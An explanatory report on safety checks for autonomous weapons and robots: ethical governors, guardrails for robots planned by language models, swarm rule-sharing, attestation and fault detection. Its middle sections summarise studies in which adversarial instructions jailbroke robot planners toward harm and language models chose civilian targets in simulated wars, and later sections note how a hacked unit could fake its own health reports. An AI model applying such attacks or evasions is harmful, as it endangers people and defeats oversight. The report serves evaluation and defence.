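Arkin's group also wanted somebody to be answerable for each mission. Its responsibility advisor takes the operator through five steps before takeoff:

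1. It checks the operator's identity and the date of their last training.
2. It offers a list of missions that a commander has approved.
3. It displays each obligation to attack in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept them one at a time.
4. It shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. It asks the operator to type their name to accept responsibility.

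During the mission, people can overrule the governor. Two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must each enter a code to allow an attack that the governor forbids. The operator must first read and acknowledge every constraint that the attack would break, and the system notifies higher authorities. One person can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the power to allow forbidden attacks.

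The logic of the override has a weakness. It combines the governor's decision with the operator's signal by an exclusive OR, so the signal reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it, the weapon holds its fire. But if an ambulance then comes into view and the governor withdraws its permission while the override is still on, the formula, taken literally, allows the weapon to fire. The two-key rule would prevent this only if the program applied it again every time the governor's decision changed. A stop command that blocked firing regardless of the governor's decision would avoid the problem.

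In the advisor's only reported test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the right rules in both. One scenario was the cemetery, and the other came from video of a helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and were then told to kill the one they had wounded. The test does not show that reading the rules changes what anyone does. Labels like Athena's made no significant difference to trainee officers' decisions, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

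### Other places for the check

The governor can refuse or adjust an attack, but it cannot initiate actions of its own. Dennis and Fisher compare it with designs that can initiate actions. A group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave small robots a consequence engine, which simulates each action the robot could take and the likely movements of people nearby, then scores the outcomes. The robot can then leave its task to keep somebody from walking into danger. A weapon with the same ability might start an attack to prevent harm, which supporters of the minimal design don't want it to be able to do.

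Ethan, a system its designers tested on simulated problems for unmanned aircraft, ranks plans by the rules they would break and picks the least bad one. A weapon rarely needs this ranking, because it can usually hold its fire. But an armed drone that is running out of battery has to come down somewhere, and a simple veto is not enough to choose the place.

Rules may also need exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules that state a response to a situation and list the conditions under which a different response replaces it. Software outside the robot's own logic enforces these rules. The governor's rule on cultural property has no such exception, so it would protect soldiers firing from among the graves.

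Engineers can also put a check at a lower level, on the machine's movement. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a filter for a navigation robot that translates written safety instructions into limits on position and motion. The filter changes the planned path as little as possible while keeping a safe margin. Such a filter might have helped in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone apparently blew up because it failed to get around a building.

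*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes a different approach and proposes dividing the authority to fire. The weapon's computer runs the rules of engagement as fixed clauses. Several officers each have a separate legal interlock, and designated kinds of attack require approval through every interlock, so one compromised component cannot authorize force. This extends the two-key idea from changing the rules to applying them. The officers' judgments appear to be coded in advance, since the proposal has them apply "at the speed of the system". The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its mission-plan example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

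### Checks on robots run by language models

Arkin's group had to translate every rule into logic by hand. Language models can now do this, so designers can write rules in ordinary English. Language models also plan what some robots do, which creates a new need for checks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports on three language models in 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent.

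*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real wars since 1945. The best proprietary models largely kept to the law, but small models that could run on a weapon's own computer broke it at rates of up to nearly 70 percent. Models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step before answering. Stronger models have come out since, but the gap between large and small ones matters for a cheap drone with no data link.

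*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which has much the same structure as the governor. A designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone and staying out of hazardous areas. One language model plans the robot's actions. Another, which users cannot send messages to, uses the robot's current map of its surroundings to turn the rules into formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen. Conventional software then checks the plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

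The researchers used adversarial instructions to push the planner toward seven kinds of harm. In simulation, 92.3 percent of these attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent succeeded with it, while RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks. The success rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2 percent when the attacker could inspect its internal state. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful tasks.

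Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that the last stage always enforces the formulas it receives, so the failures came from wrong or missing formulas. Some scenes were hard because the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. Here too the check depends on perception. In one trial the robot's map contained no people at the start, so RoboGuard produced no rule to protect them until the robot found someone.

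RoboGuard did much worse in a test by the makers of a rival system called SafeGate. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, gave five systems the same 230 robot commands, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
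| SELP, a planner with built-in constraints | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with safety instructions | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with safety instructions | 12.0% | 0% |

SafeGate has a language model list everything that could go wrong with a command. It matches each hazard to a template that people wrote, then uses fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask the user a question. If SafeGate accepts the command, it monitors the robot during the task and permanently halts it at the first violation. RoboGuard probably did worse than SafeGate because many hazards depended on details the command left out, such as the contents of a bottle, and no rule written beforehand covered them. But Obi's team both wrote the first set of templates and ran the comparison, which may have favored SafeGate.

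Zero failures in 100 attempts is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. SafeGate requested clarification on only 28.3 percent of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3 percent for GPT-4o. That low rate is worrying for a weapon because ambiguous scenes are common in war. A drone without a data link cannot get an answer from an operator, so its designers would have to treat every request for clarification as a refusal.

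*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how software can write rules for robots, called "constitutions", from images of everyday scenes and hospital reports of injuries. With the best constitution, a model agreed with human judgments 84.3 percent of the time. Automatic amendments raised the agreement for one constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. People can read and edit a constitution, which is an advantage over a trained network, but one disagreement in six would be far too many for a weapon.

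These robots also have an easier task than a weapon does, because they can follow some version of "do not harm people", whereas a weapon's rules must let it harm some people but not others. None of the three robot studies measured how well a check makes that distinction.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a military version of this check. In its simulation of a guarded checkpoint, a program selects the three rules whose wording best matches an incoming command. A language model uses those rules to plan what the drones and ground robots should do, and the same model, given different instructions, then judges the plan. For example, a command to send everything to the east gate conflicts with a rule that every gate must keep at least one vehicle.

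Gemma-2B, the smallest of the four models, succeeded on all ten commands, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed in every scenario that tested the rules. Ten commands are too few to establish an error rate, and a larger test might expose weaknesses in the design. A model that evaluates its own plans is likely to repeat its mistakes, and its evaluation was also one of the two measures of success. The program selects only three rules and may miss a relevant one, whereas the governor tests every active constraint.

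The checkpoint system also took an average of 4.2 to 6.8 seconds from command to completion on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 83 to 136 meters in that time. Designers could have the model translate the rules before launch and run only the logical test in flight, but the weapon would then have rules only for the kinds of object someone had anticipated.

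## Carrying the rules across a network

Every check described so far runs inside one machine, with one copy of the rules and one view of the scene. When twelve drones share a mission, each has its own copy and its own view. The copies may differ because an update reached only some of the drones, and the views differ because the drones are in different places. A drone that loses its radio link can't receive information from the others. Even with perfect links, the group may do more harm than the rules would allow any one drone to do.

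### Where to keep the rules

A control station or a lead drone could hold the rules and approve or refuse every attack. The group then has a single version of the rules, changes take effect at once, and the station can add up the harm from all the attacks. But every attack depends on a two-way radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the drones. An enemy who captured the station would control the rules for the whole group.

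Alternatively, every drone can carry its own copy of the rules. This suits a swarm, in which each unit follows fairly simple local rules, as Longo (2026) explains in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*. The check still works in radio silence, and capturing one drone exposes only one working copy. However, the copies can become inconsistent, and no drone can check whether the group as a whole is within its limits.

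Designers can also combine the two by giving each drone a basic set of prohibitions that no radio message can remove and letting the control station add more. Most errors then prevent attacks. Designers still have to decide which attacks a drone may carry out on its onboard rules alone, because a jammer can disarm the group if every attack needs the station's approval.

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), which came out of a NATO workshop on software that defends military computer networks, describes a two-tier design in which learning software controls only the nonlethal functions. Conventional software or a person controls the weapons, which the learning software physically cannot access. A networked drone could keep its coordination software in the nonlethal tier, so that a false message might send it to the wrong place but could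 not make it fire its gun. This would do little to limit the harm from false messages to a drone that explodes on impact, because such a drone attacks by flying into its target.

When the rules change, some drones may be left with old copies. Suppose a commander adds a new field hospital to the map and only nine of the twelve drones receive the update. If every message carries a version number, the drones can detect the mismatch and pass on the newer map. In the meantime, a drone that has both versions can follow the prohibitions in both, which protects the new hospital immediately. If the update removes a hospital that has moved, the old site stays protected for longer than necessary, which at worst means a missed attack. But a drone that has received no message about the update will still use only the old map.

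Drones with identical rules can still reach different decisions. Suppose one drone is about to attack a truck, and another can see an ambulance behind it. If each drone relies on its own view, the attack goes ahead. Letting any drone veto an attack would protect the ambulance, but if twelve drones each raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, independently, false alarms would block 46 percent of attacks. A majority vote would remove most false alarms, but it would also overrule the only drone that can see the ambulance. It may be better for drones to share what they have detected and where, so that the attacker can add the ambulance to its map and repeat its check. This takes more bandwidth than a vote and requires the drones to agree closely on positions.

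### When every drone complies but the group does not

Suppose four drones attack the same fuel depot under a limit of 1 expected civilian death per attack. Each drone calculates 0.6 expected deaths for its own attack, so all four attacks pass the check, but the combined total is 2.4. In general, if *Hᵢ* is the expected harm drone *i* calculates for its attack and *L* is the limit, each drone checks that *Hᵢ* ≤ *L*. With *n* drones, the total expected harm can reach *nL* without any drone breaking its rule.

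The figure of 2.4 assumes that each attack endangers different people. If the same two people are near the depot every time, and each attack has a 30 percent chance of killing each of them, one attack still has an expected toll of 0.6. Four independent attacks then have an expected toll of

2 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 1.52.

The total is lower because each person can be killed only once, but it still exceeds the limit. To calculate the total, the drones would need to detect whether their counts include the same people.

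Military advantage does not add up in the same way. Each drone weighs its 0.6 deaths against the full value of the depot, although the group can destroy the depot only once. After one attack succeeds, the other three drones would gain almost nothing by attacking, so hardly any civilian harm they caused could be proportionate. A group check therefore has to compare the combined harm with the advantage of the whole operation.

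The commander could divide the limit before launch and allow each drone 0.25 expected deaths. This requires no radio, but none of the four drones could then carry out an attack with 0.6 expected deaths, even though one such attack would be acceptable. Giving the whole limit to one drone would allow that attack, but the others could not take over if the enemy shot that drone down.

A shared running total would be more flexible. The first drone claims 0.6, which leaves 0.4, and the next drone has to find a less harmful way to attack or hold its fire. Arkin's ethical adaptor keeps a total too, but only for one robot, and only after each attack. A shared total would need several things:

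- A common label for each objective, so that drones with slightly different coordinates know they are attacking the same depot.
- A common method of estimating harm, including a way to recognize people whom another drone has already counted.
- Claims made before an attack rather than reports made afterwards.
- A fixed order for the claims. Otherwise two drones could read a total of zero at the same moment and both conclude that 0.6 fits.
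- A unique number for each claim, so that a repeated message does not count twice.
- A rule for claims by drones that disappear.

This scheme can fail when messages are lost. Suppose each drone keeps its own total by adding up the claims it receives, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of missing a message. In a group of four, the chance that all three other drones receive a claim is 73 percent. In a group of twelve, the chance that all eleven others receive it is only 31 percent. A drone that misses a claim calculates too low a total, so the group may exceed its limit.

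A single keeper of the total, such as the lead drone, avoids that error but introduces others. If the keeper's approval message is lost, the drone does not attack, but its 0.6 stays in the total and blocks attacks that would have been acceptable. If a drone receives approval and then stops transmitting, the keeper cannot determine whether it attacked or crashed on the way, so the safe choice is to count the 0.6 as used. If the radio network splits in two and each half appoints its own keeper, each half could use up the full limit.

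Repeating messages makes these errors rarer, but computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no fixed number of acknowledgments over an unreliable link can guarantee that both ends agree. Designers must therefore choose between a group that may exceed its limit and one that an enemy can stop by jamming. No published weapon design appears to include such a shared total.

If the group exceeds its limit, it may be hard to say who is responsible, since every drone followed its rules. Longo warns that without clearly assigned roles, people tend to blame the operator closest to the system. In this example, it would be fairer to blame whoever set the limit per attack instead of per objective.

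### What a drone does when it loses contact

Kott and colleagues expect most mobile military systems to lose their connections at times, sometimes because somebody forces them to. Designers therefore have to choose a default behavior in advance:

| Default for a cut-off drone | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire until contact returns | No attack relies on outdated rules | An enemy can disarm the group by jamming it |
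| Continue under the last orders | Jamming does not stop the mission | The drone cannot learn of a new hospital or a ceasefire |
| Continue until a permission expires | Limits how outdated the rules can become | Somebody has to choose the time limit, and the drone needs a reliable clock |
| Go to a fallback location | Suits a weapon that cannot wait, such as a falling bomb | People may have moved into the location |

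An expiring permission is a reasonable compromise if it lasts only a short time. At 20 meters per second, a drone with a five-minute permission could fly 6 kilometers on outdated rules. A swarm that keeps radio silence, like the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, could not renew its permissions, so each drone would need one that lasts the whole flight.

### Writing and checking orders: the Ethical Control project

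The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked out in detail how to give unmanned vehicles orders that include constraints. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe the method in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, and developed it with funding from the weapons manufacturer Raytheon. They want commanders to be confident that robots will follow their orders and "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

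The approach grew out of experience with two underwater robots. The software of the first, Phoenix, used general logical reasoning to control its missions, and the researchers came to realize that they could not, in general, prove such missions correct. For its successor, Aries, they used simpler logic with a finite number of states, which let them check every possible outcome. The current method keeps that restriction and works as follows:

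1. Planners divide a mission into goals, such as launching, finding a sailor who has fallen overboard, and tracking the sailor until rescue. Each goal can end only in success, failure or an exception, and the order specifies what comes next in each case. The researchers added exceptions when they began to include ethical constraints, because a robot may have to abandon a goal that would break one.
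2. Planners add the rules of engagement as conditions on the goals or as constraints on the mission. Examples are safe zones, periods when a permission is valid, and time limits on delegated authority.
3. They write the order in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format that people can read and that software can translate for different robots. A program checks for missing parts and impossible values.
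4. Another program breaks the order into short statements that link a subject to an object, for example that one goal follows another. Reasoning software compares these statements with a formal vocabulary of missions and looks for contradictions.
5. Planners rehearse the mission in a simulator that models how the vehicle moves.
6. The commander approves the order. A digital signature would let the robot verify who sent it, and encryption would keep an enemy from reading it.

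These checks can find rules that conflict, but they cannot easily find a missing rule. For example, an order that never mentions hospitals can still be consistent. The Naval Postgraduate School's project website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, contains the queries the team ran on its practice missions. These queries list each mission's goals and branches, find the first goal, and look for goals that lead back to themselves and could cause an endless loop. The team still plans to write queries that check whether the necessary ethical constraints are present.

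The website also describes a program from December 2020 that can test every variation of a mission. Each goal has only three possible outcomes, so a mission with eight goals and no loops has a manageable number of sequences, at most 3⁸ = 6,561. The test covers the decisions in the mission order, but not whether a robot will be right when it reports that it has identified a ship.

In the hardest of the four practice missions, a group of robots guards a naval force, and an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the radio signals of a warship. Under one set of orders, the robots react immediately and attack the hospital ship, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. Under the other, before attacking, the robots must compare the signal with other evidence about the ship's identity, and a person must authorize lethal force. The robots hold their fire, report the threat and search for whoever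 caused it.

The researchers wrote both sets of orders, so the different outcomes illustrate the method but do not test it. Still, the example shows a limit of sharing information across a network. Every robot receives the same false signal, so another robot's report would only seem to confirm the mistake, and a vote would not correct it. The requirement for human approval prevents the attack, and a robot that has lost contact could comply only by holding its fire.

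Most of the work so far concerns single robots. In 2020 the team was still testing the version of its language for missions with several participants. Brutzman and colleagues suggest that planning software could compare the orders for a whole group to prevent collisions and assign each robot a zone for its weapons. Separate zones would reduce the chance that four drones attack one depot and would work without radio in flight, but they would not limit the total harm.

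Brutzman and colleagues also warn that missing a single message, such as one granting a human permission, can invalidate everything a robot does afterwards. As future work, they propose a shared ledger in which ships, aircraft and ground systems record every message sent and received, with no central hub. A gap in the ledger would reveal a missing message, but a robot cut off from the network could not look up its contents. The ledger would be more useful after an incident. If an enemy captured a robot and used it to attack a neutral ship, the records could prove that the robot's original commander had not ordered the attack.

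### Golden Horde

The US Air Force has tested preset rules on real weapons that communicate with one another. In its Golden Horde program, it dropped Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided bomb, modified with added radios, sensors and computers. Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* describes their software as a playbook. Before the flight, planners load group behaviors called plays, along with the rules of engagement. The bombs can choose only among those plays and, according to Janes, cannot violate the rules.

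*AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, the Air Force Research Laboratory's official account, describes the first test, which took place on December 15, 2020. An F-16 released two bombs, which established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software checked the jammer against the rules of engagement and determined that it was not the highest-priority target. The bombs then jointly identified the two highest-priority targets. But because of what the laboratory calls "an improper weapon software load", the resulting commands never reached the navigation system. Without the new target locations, the bombs hit a fail-safe location.

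The rules and the cooperation therefore appear to have worked, and the fault lay between the computer that made the decision and the system that steered the bomb. A guarantee that the software cannot choose a forbidden target does not cover that connection. The fallback kept the error harmless on a test range because the bombs did not need a new message to use it. If the bombs had been designed to fly to their targets unless they received an order to turn away, the same fault would have led to an attack that the rules had just forbidden.

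The laboratory fixed the fault and checked the new software in simulations with the actual hardware. On February 19, 2021, four bombs found a target that appeared during the flight, followed their rules, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* also reports that the program canceled planned flights with air-launched decoys and would move toward simulation.

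The last test, on May 25, 2021, used six bombs from two aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that two of the bombs attacked a single target at the same time. In a real war, two acceptable estimates of civilian harm might add up to an unacceptable one in this kind of attack.

The laboratory calls the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and choose only approved plays. But in the first two tests they selected targets after release without further human action, so they arguably count as autonomous weapons. In its accounts, the laboratory describes only one rule in any detail, which concerns the priority of targets, and does not mention rules about hospitals, civilians or total harm. The tests are good evidence that a few bombs can apply preset rules together, but they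 do not show whether the same software could apply the rules that protect people.

### Who may change the rules

In the May 2021 test, a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target mid-flight. The laboratory wanted to show that the bombs could take orders from a wider command network. It did not explain in its announcement how the bombs verified the message or whether they checked the new target against their rules. Anyone who can send such a message can redirect the whole group, so somebody has to decide who may send one.

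Anyone who can update every unit at once can also spread a mistake to all of them. Adding a restriction is less dangerous than removing one. If an officer wrongly adds a protected site, the usual result is a missed attack, so it makes sense to let any authorized officer add one within seconds. Removing a site can get people killed, which is a reason to require two people, as Arkin's two-key rule does for the laws of war.

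Like commanders, a company that supplies the AI model may be able to influence how the model behaves. This became a legal issue in 2026 in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The dispute concerned Claude's use in the Pentagon's information systems, not rules stored in a weapon.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the Pentagon to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept these terms, and that it refused the day before. In early March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal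 within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts, arguing that the Pentagon was punishing it for refusing to remove its limits and violating its rights to free speech and due process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company also argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by requiring it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

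The government argued that the military should not have to depend on a model its supplier could influence, or on a supplier it did not trust. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas also raised the unpredictability of AI models. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

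On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its model was a security risk, and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unlawful retaliation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings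 that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

A supplier that can alter a model after delivery could weaken the model's constraints, by mistake or because someone has hacked the supplier, so an army has good reason to prevent that. It could keep a fixed copy of the model and accept only rules that its own officers have signed. But then only the contract would enforce the supplier's limits, and an army that wanted to remove a constraint would face no technical obstacle. Requiring signatures from both the army and the supplier would create such an obstacle, but it would also give a private company a veto over military orders. The Pentagon has already refused to accept much weaker limits in a contract.

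## Detecting a faulty or hacked unit

Requiring signatures on new rules protects a drone only while it still runs the software that checks them. If somebody has replaced that software, or if a camera or motor has failed, the other drones in the group need a way to detect this. They can query the drone about its condition or observe it themselves.

### Self-checks and attestation

A self-check has the best access to information, because a drone's computer can read its own battery voltage, motor commands and sensor signals. In *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Christensen trained neural networks to detect faults in real robots from this kind of data. Christensen recorded the robots' sensor data and control signals during three tasks, both in normal operation and after deliberately introducing faults. The networks learned to distinguish the two conditions, and a single network could recognize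 several faults in both sensors and motors.

This method misses some faults. Millard (2016) notes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that a robot waiting in place sends no commands to its motors, so the network cannot detect a motor failure. The network may also classify a fault as normal behavior if its training did not include that fault. Other faults, such as a dead battery, a short circuit on the main board or a bug that freezes the program, stop the check from running. A robot with a broken radio may detect its own fault but be unable to report it.

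Hacking is a worse problem than a fault, because a self-check is software, and an intruder who controls the software can make it report that everything is fine. Signing the report does not help, since a signature shows which drone sent the report, not whether it is true. A hacked drone's report on itself is therefore worthless unless it comes from hardware that the intruder does not control.

Remote attestation provides such hardware, in the form of a protected chip that proves which software is running. The chip holds a secret signing key that the drone's main computer cannot read. A typical design works like this:

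1. When the drone starts, a small unalterable program calculates a fingerprint of the next program before running it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the program changes.
2. Each program does the same for the one after it, until the chain covers all the software.
3. The chip combines the fingerprints into a single value *R*. For each new fingerprint *m*, it replaces *R* with hash(*R*, *m*). Software can add entries, but it cannot remove one or set *R* to a value of its choice.
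4. Another drone sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the random number together with *R*.
6. The other drone checks the signature and compares *R* with the value for approved software. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an answer recorded before the attack.

If designers include the stored rules and maps in the chain, attestation can also detect that somebody has deleted a hospital from one drone's map. But a drone that has missed an update will fail the same test, so it would make sense to send it the current map before treating it as compromised.

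Attestation shows which software a drone loaded, but approved software can still make mistakes. An approved program that mistakes an ambulance for an armored truck still passes the test, as does a drone with a cracked lens or a satellite receiver that is picking up false signals. An intruder may also exploit a flaw in an approved program after it has started. Basic attestation measures programs as they load, so *R* stays the same even when the program's behavior changes later. Repeating the measurement in flight can detect some of these attacks, but not all.

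An enemy who captures a drone may also manage to extract the key from its chip and can then sign any answer. Attestation also requires contact, so a drone that does not reply may be hacked, or it may only be jammed or behind a hill.

### How robots check one another

The simplest way to check a unit from outside is to treat a missing signal as a sign of failure. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) copied the way some fireflies flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to match its neighbors. Once the group is synchronized, the others treat any robot that does not flash as faulty. A robot can also stop flashing on purpose when it finds a fault in itself, which lets the group learn of problems that only a self-check can detect.

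The method worked in simulation and on ten real robots. Working robots drove to one that had stopped flashing and gripped it to simulate a repair, and the group survived a fairly high failure rate. But Millard points out that the experiments covered only complete failures. A robot with a broken motor can still flash on time, and partly broken robots disrupt a swarm more than fully broken ones do. A hacked drone would keep flashing too. Radio jamming cannot block the lights, but the enemy can see them.

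To catch partial failures, robots have to observe how their neighbors behave. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) simulated 20 small wheeled robots in an arena three meters square. Each robot measures the distance and direction of every neighbor within a meter. It reduces its observations to six yes-or-no features, such as whether the neighbor is moving, whether another robot is within 15 centimeters of it, and whether it turns when no other robot is near. A program modeled on the immune system then classifies combinations shared by many robots as normal and rare ones as abnormal. After nine seconds, the robots spend one second voting, and a verdict needs more than five votes.

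The researchers gave one robot a fault and measured how much of the time the group identified it. They tried seven faults in five group tasks. In the four tasks where all the robots behave alike, the results were:

| Fault | Share of time the group identified the robot |
|---|---|
| One or both motors stopped, or proximity sensors stuck at maximum or giving random values | 89% on average |
| Proximity sensors stuck at zero | 55% |
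| False readings from the sensor that locates neighbors | 32% |

The fifth task was foraging, in which robots take on different roles. When a robot's sensor gave false readings about its neighbors during this task, the group identified that robot only 1 percent of the time. Robots that were exploring or returning to the nest did not use that sensor, so the fault did not change how they moved. In some other cases, healthy robots moved out of the faulty robot's way, which hid its fault.

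The group wrongly flagged healthy robots only 1 to 3 percent of the time, depending on the task. Some of these robots had started far from the others and were late to join a flock, so their behavior was unusual but not faulty. A drone flying around a radio mast could cause the same kind of false alarm.

The method is less suited to hacked units, because three of the six features rely on a turning rate that the observed robot measures and reports itself, and an intruder could falsify it. The method is also slow. In preliminary trials, detection took 51 seconds on average, and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks were out of step, while the drone in the hospital example arrives after 50 seconds. A shorter observation period would speed up detection, but Tarapore and colleagues found that longer periods always reduced false alarms.

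Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, replaced the yes-or-no features with numbers, such as the distance to the nearest neighbor, and trained machine-learning classifiers on examples of healthy and faulty robots. In simulation, this often did better than the 2017 method and remained effective when many robots were faulty. However, two of the five numbers are wheel speeds that the observed robot reports about itself. The researchers also distinguish detecting malfunctioning robots from detecting adversarial ones.

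In Millard's method, each robot uses a small onboard simulator to predict what a healthy neighbor would do in the same situation, then compares the prediction with what the neighbor did. A large difference counts as a fault. Millard tried this on one real robot and then in a simulated swarm. Since the standard does not come from the majority, the method could in principle catch a fault that most of the group shares. It requires an accurate model of correct behavior, which is hard to supply for robots that adapt as they go. The observer must also know what its neighbor is reacting to. If the simulation leaves out a radio mast, a drone that swerves to avoid the mast will look faulty.

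Most of these experiments introduced a sudden fault into one robot or a few. Real machines also wear out gradually, and all at the same time. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms with an Artificial* Antibody Population Model, simulated groups of up to 20 robots whose motors and sensors slowly degraded. Each robot stores five-second samples of its own behavior, including speed, turning and power use, and keeps a score *x* for each sample. The score changes at the rate

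*m*(self) × [1 + *k*₁ *m*(known faults)] − *k*₂ Σ *m*(neighbor) − *k*₃,

where *m* measures how closely the sample matches the robot's own recent behavior, a library of known faults, or the recent behavior of each neighbor. The constants *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ set the weight of each part. A pattern that one robot keeps repeating and the others do not show will push *x* past a threshold of 1, and the robot then counts as faulty.

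O'Keeffe wanted to detect robots once a motor or sensor fell below 75 percent of perfect condition. With one of ten robots degrading and no library of known faults, the model flagged worn motors for 64 to 78 percent of the time they spent below that level. With a library, the figure rose to between 79 and 86 percent. The median false-alarm rate was zero in these tests, but the alarms for motors came late, typically when their condition had fallen to between 40 and 60 percent. With one version of the library for sensor faults, the model also raised frequent false alarms in later tests, sometimes at least as many as true ones.

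The model needs about five robots to work reliably. It also performed worse once six or more of the ten robots were degrading, partly because a healthy robot could then become the outlier. Like the 2017 method, it depends on truthful reporting, since each robot measures its own motors. O'Keeffe acknowledges that a faulty robot may be "unable or unwilling" to identify its own condition, and an attacker would have good reason to make a hacked robot send its neighbors a false record.

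Faults that come and go are even harder to detect. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, simulated robots flying in formation behind a leader. Each robot learns its position relative to others through a chain of messages, and it sets up backup chains before a fault occurs. It then tests statistically whether the data from the main chain differ from the backup data. If enough of the backups, typically at least half, indicate a fault, the robot switches to one of them until the main chain is stable again. A false alarm does little damage, because the robot only changes where it gets its information.

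The test performed worst when faults were rare. In a group of 20 with one faulty source, it caught about 22 percent of faults when they occurred 1 percent of the time, and about 90 percent at the highest fault rates. With little radio noise, false alarms fell from 33 percent at the lowest fault rate to below 10 percent once faults occurred about 35 percent of the time. The test is therefore poorly suited to catching a hacked drone, which may send a false position only once, at a critical moment.

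In a larger test with 200 robots, nearly all of them kept their places while each had a 10 percent chance of a fault every second. Without the method, the whole formation broke down within 25 seconds. When the researchers then raised the fault rate to 35 percent for 20 seconds, about half the robots were lost by the end. Oğuz and colleagues assume that the leader is sound, though an enemy could choose to attack it. They also assume that at least one chain is free of faults, and they tested only errors that add an offset to a position.

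### How many alarms are correct

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when bad units are rare. Suppose one drone in a group of 100 is compromised, and a single observer's check catches 95 percent of bad units and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy ones. On average, the check yields 0.95 true alarms and 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 false ones, so only about 32 percent of alarms are correct. A network that excluded every flagged drone would lose about two healthy drones for each compromised one it removed.

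In general, if *p* is the share of units that are bad, *d* the share of bad units that the check catches and *f* the share of healthy units that it flags, the share of correct alarms is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

| Bad units | Bad units caught | Healthy units flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 2% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
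| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 5% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but catching every bad unit hardly helps. The 2 percent false-alarm rate in this example is close to what Tarapore and colleagues measured, although their figure is a share of time and already includes the effect of voting. The 95 percent detection rate is higher than their average even for the faults they detected best.

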